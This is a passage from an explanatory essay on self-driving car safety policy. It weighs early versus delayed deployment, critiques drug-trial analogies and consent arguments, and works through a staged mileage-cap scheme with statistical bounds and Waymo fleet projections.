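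Early crashes could also turn the public against the cars. If an early launch led to a scandal and the cars returned only in 2050, by then 90% safer, they would save about 250,000 lives by 2070 in the simplified model. That is less than half as many as a launch in 2040 would save. Waiting would then be the better choice if the chance of such a scandal were above 63%. So far the damage has been more limited. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024, 14 months after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo's total driverless mileage grew sevenfold over those 14 months.

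Kalra took the danger seriously and told RAND's interviewer that the right answer was probably somewhere between cars that are just better than average and cars that are nearly perfect. The report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), says that a middle ground "may prove to save the most lives overall", but people who cite the report for the claim that 10% is enough tend to leave this out.

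### The comparison with a drug trial

Both sides of the dispute have used arguments from medicine. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argued in The New York Times in December 2025 that self-driving cars are a public health breakthrough. Doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving the other patients a placebo, and he thinks Waymo's results are that good.

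Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, sets this against a passage by either Bishop or Seiberth, who together wrote *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* (2026). Bishop and Seiberth are a professor of cognitive computing and a consultant to the car industry. The writer argues that a drug trial with so many deaths "would surely have been halted", followed by major investigations. The writer rejects the reply that human drivers would have killed people anyway, since a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse deaths by saying that people die of cancer. Schneier finds both arguments compelling.

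The *Green Book* passage is wrong about how trials work, as several of Schneier's readers pointed out. People die in most trials of cancer drugs. The monitors compare deaths among patients who get the drug with deaths in the control group, and they stop the trial if the drug seems to be making things worse. By that test Waymo's trial would continue, because its cars have been in fewer known fatal crashes than average drivers would have been over the same distance. The demand for investigations is much stronger, because a single death can reveal a fault that the company could fix, however its cars compare with average drivers.

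Slotkin's version doesn't follow the practice of a trial, whose monitors decide in advance which outcome will count and how large a difference would justify stopping. He cited a fall of more than 90% in some of the worst kinds of crash, including those at intersections and with pedestrians. He concluded in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025) that the cars could eliminate crashes as a leading cause of death. But his data covered only about 100 million miles. Average drivers would be in roughly two fatal crashes over that distance, so no result could have shown an overwhelming benefit for deaths.

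He also suggested that the benefits might grow faster than adoption, and gave a hypothetical example in which 30% adoption cuts deaths by 40%. Even if the new cars never killed anyone, a cut that large would require the drivers they replaced to be a third more dangerous than average, or everyone else to drive more safely around them. The replaced drivers could be that dangerous if robotaxis mainly took people home from bars.

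A drug also stays the same compound after its trial, while a driving system gets regular updates. The comparison helps critics most on the question of consent. Patients agree to join a trial and can leave. Robotaxi riders have given some form of consent, but a cyclist in the next lane hasn't. Streetsblog Los Angeles' *Congress Can’t Let Self-Driving Car Makers Treat People as Guinea Pigs* (2018) reported this complaint from consumer and safety groups that opposed a bill that would have let each manufacturer put 100,000 self-driving vehicles on the road within three years.

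Other road users haven't consented to the testing, but the usual reply is that they haven't consented to human drivers either. *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* compares the risk of testing with the risk we accept when teenagers learn to drive. Individual consent can't be the standard, because no learner could drive on public roads if every other road user had to agree. But teenagers have to pass a test, and each is only one driver, while the same software can drive thousands of cars at once.

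Under a more workable standard, a public authority decides on behalf of the people exposed to the risk, who can find out what is happening and could reasonably accept the terms. Pedestrians have good reason to accept Waymo's present fleet because it injures far fewer of them per mile than human drivers do. They have good reason to accept a new company's first cars, whose failure rate is unknown, only if there are few of them and someone is monitoring them. Injured people also need to be free to talk and to sue. Stanford CIS (2026) counts forced arbitration and buying victims' silence as betrayals of trust.

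### Raising the cap in steps

Staged deployment is a compromise between the two sides. The regulator allows the cars on the road before the proof exists but caps their miles, so that the expected harm stays small even at the worst failure rate the data allow. Waymo's Safety Board can cap a new release's miles in the same way. If the cars' record is good, the worst plausible rate falls and the regulator raises the cap. This resembles the confidence bootstrapping of Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, except that here a crash slows the fleet's growth without erasing its record.

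Suppose the regulator will accept at most three expected serious-injury-or-worse crashes in any stage. After n miles with no such crash, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/n. The next stage may therefore cover

3 / (3/n) = n miles,

so each clean stage lets the company double its total. The first million miles have to rest on simulation and supervised testing. Human drivers would have about 0.2 serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet ten times worse would have about two.

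| Miles so far, with no serious crash | Upper bound per million miles | Miles allowed next | Expected crashes at the bound | Expected for human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.0 | 1 million | 3 | 0.2 |
| 2 million | 1.5 | 2 million | 3 | 0.4 |
| 4 million | 0.75 | 4 million | 3 | 0.8 |
| 8 million | 0.37 | 8 million | 3 | 1.7 |
| 16 million | 0.19 | 16 million | 3 | 3.4 |

By the last row, even the worst plausible rate is below the human rate, so the cap has served its purpose. Checking after every stage makes confidence in the final claim slightly lower than 95%. If one serious crash happened during the first 8 million miles, the bound would be 4.7/8 = 0.59 per million and the next stage would shrink from 8 million miles to 5 million. A fleet five times as dangerous as human drivers would probably have about three serious crashes in its first 3 million miles. Human drivers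 would have three or more over that distance less than 3% of the time, so the regulator would have good grounds to stop the fleet.

With three-month stages, a company with a clean record could reach 8 million driverless miles in a year. Waymo took about three years from opening its driverless service to reach 7.1 million. Its total then doubled about every five months until the end of 2024, and about every seven months after that. Such a cap would hardly have slowed Waymo, so the delay would have led to almost no deaths.

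The same check works for Waymo's plans. According to Stumpf, the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. If each car keeps driving about 1,000 miles a week, the fleet will have driven around 400 million miles in total by the end of 2026 and will drive another 730 million in 2027. With three fatal crashes by the end of 2026, counting the one in Dallas and assuming no new ones, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.019 per million miles. Even at that pessimistic rate, the fleet would have 14 fatal crashes in 2027, about one more than the 13 expected from average drivers covering the same distance on surface streets.

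The 2018 bill shows the danger of a cap that isn't tied to the evidence. A company with ten million death-free miles could rule out only death rates above 0.3 per million miles. At that rate, 100,000 cars driven as much as the average American drives would kill about 400 people a year, compared with 15 if humans drove them.

How much harm to accept in each stage is a political choice. The regulator also has to decide what counts as the same car on the same roads. For example, sixteen million miles on city streets shouldn't be enough to approve freeway driving, which would need its own, smaller cap.

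New software raises the same question, but a cap on its use also limits the evidence of faults. If Waymo had first installed its August 2025 release on a tenth of its cars, we would expect about one school-bus citation by mid-November instead of 12, but the company would also have had a tenth as much evidence that something was wrong.
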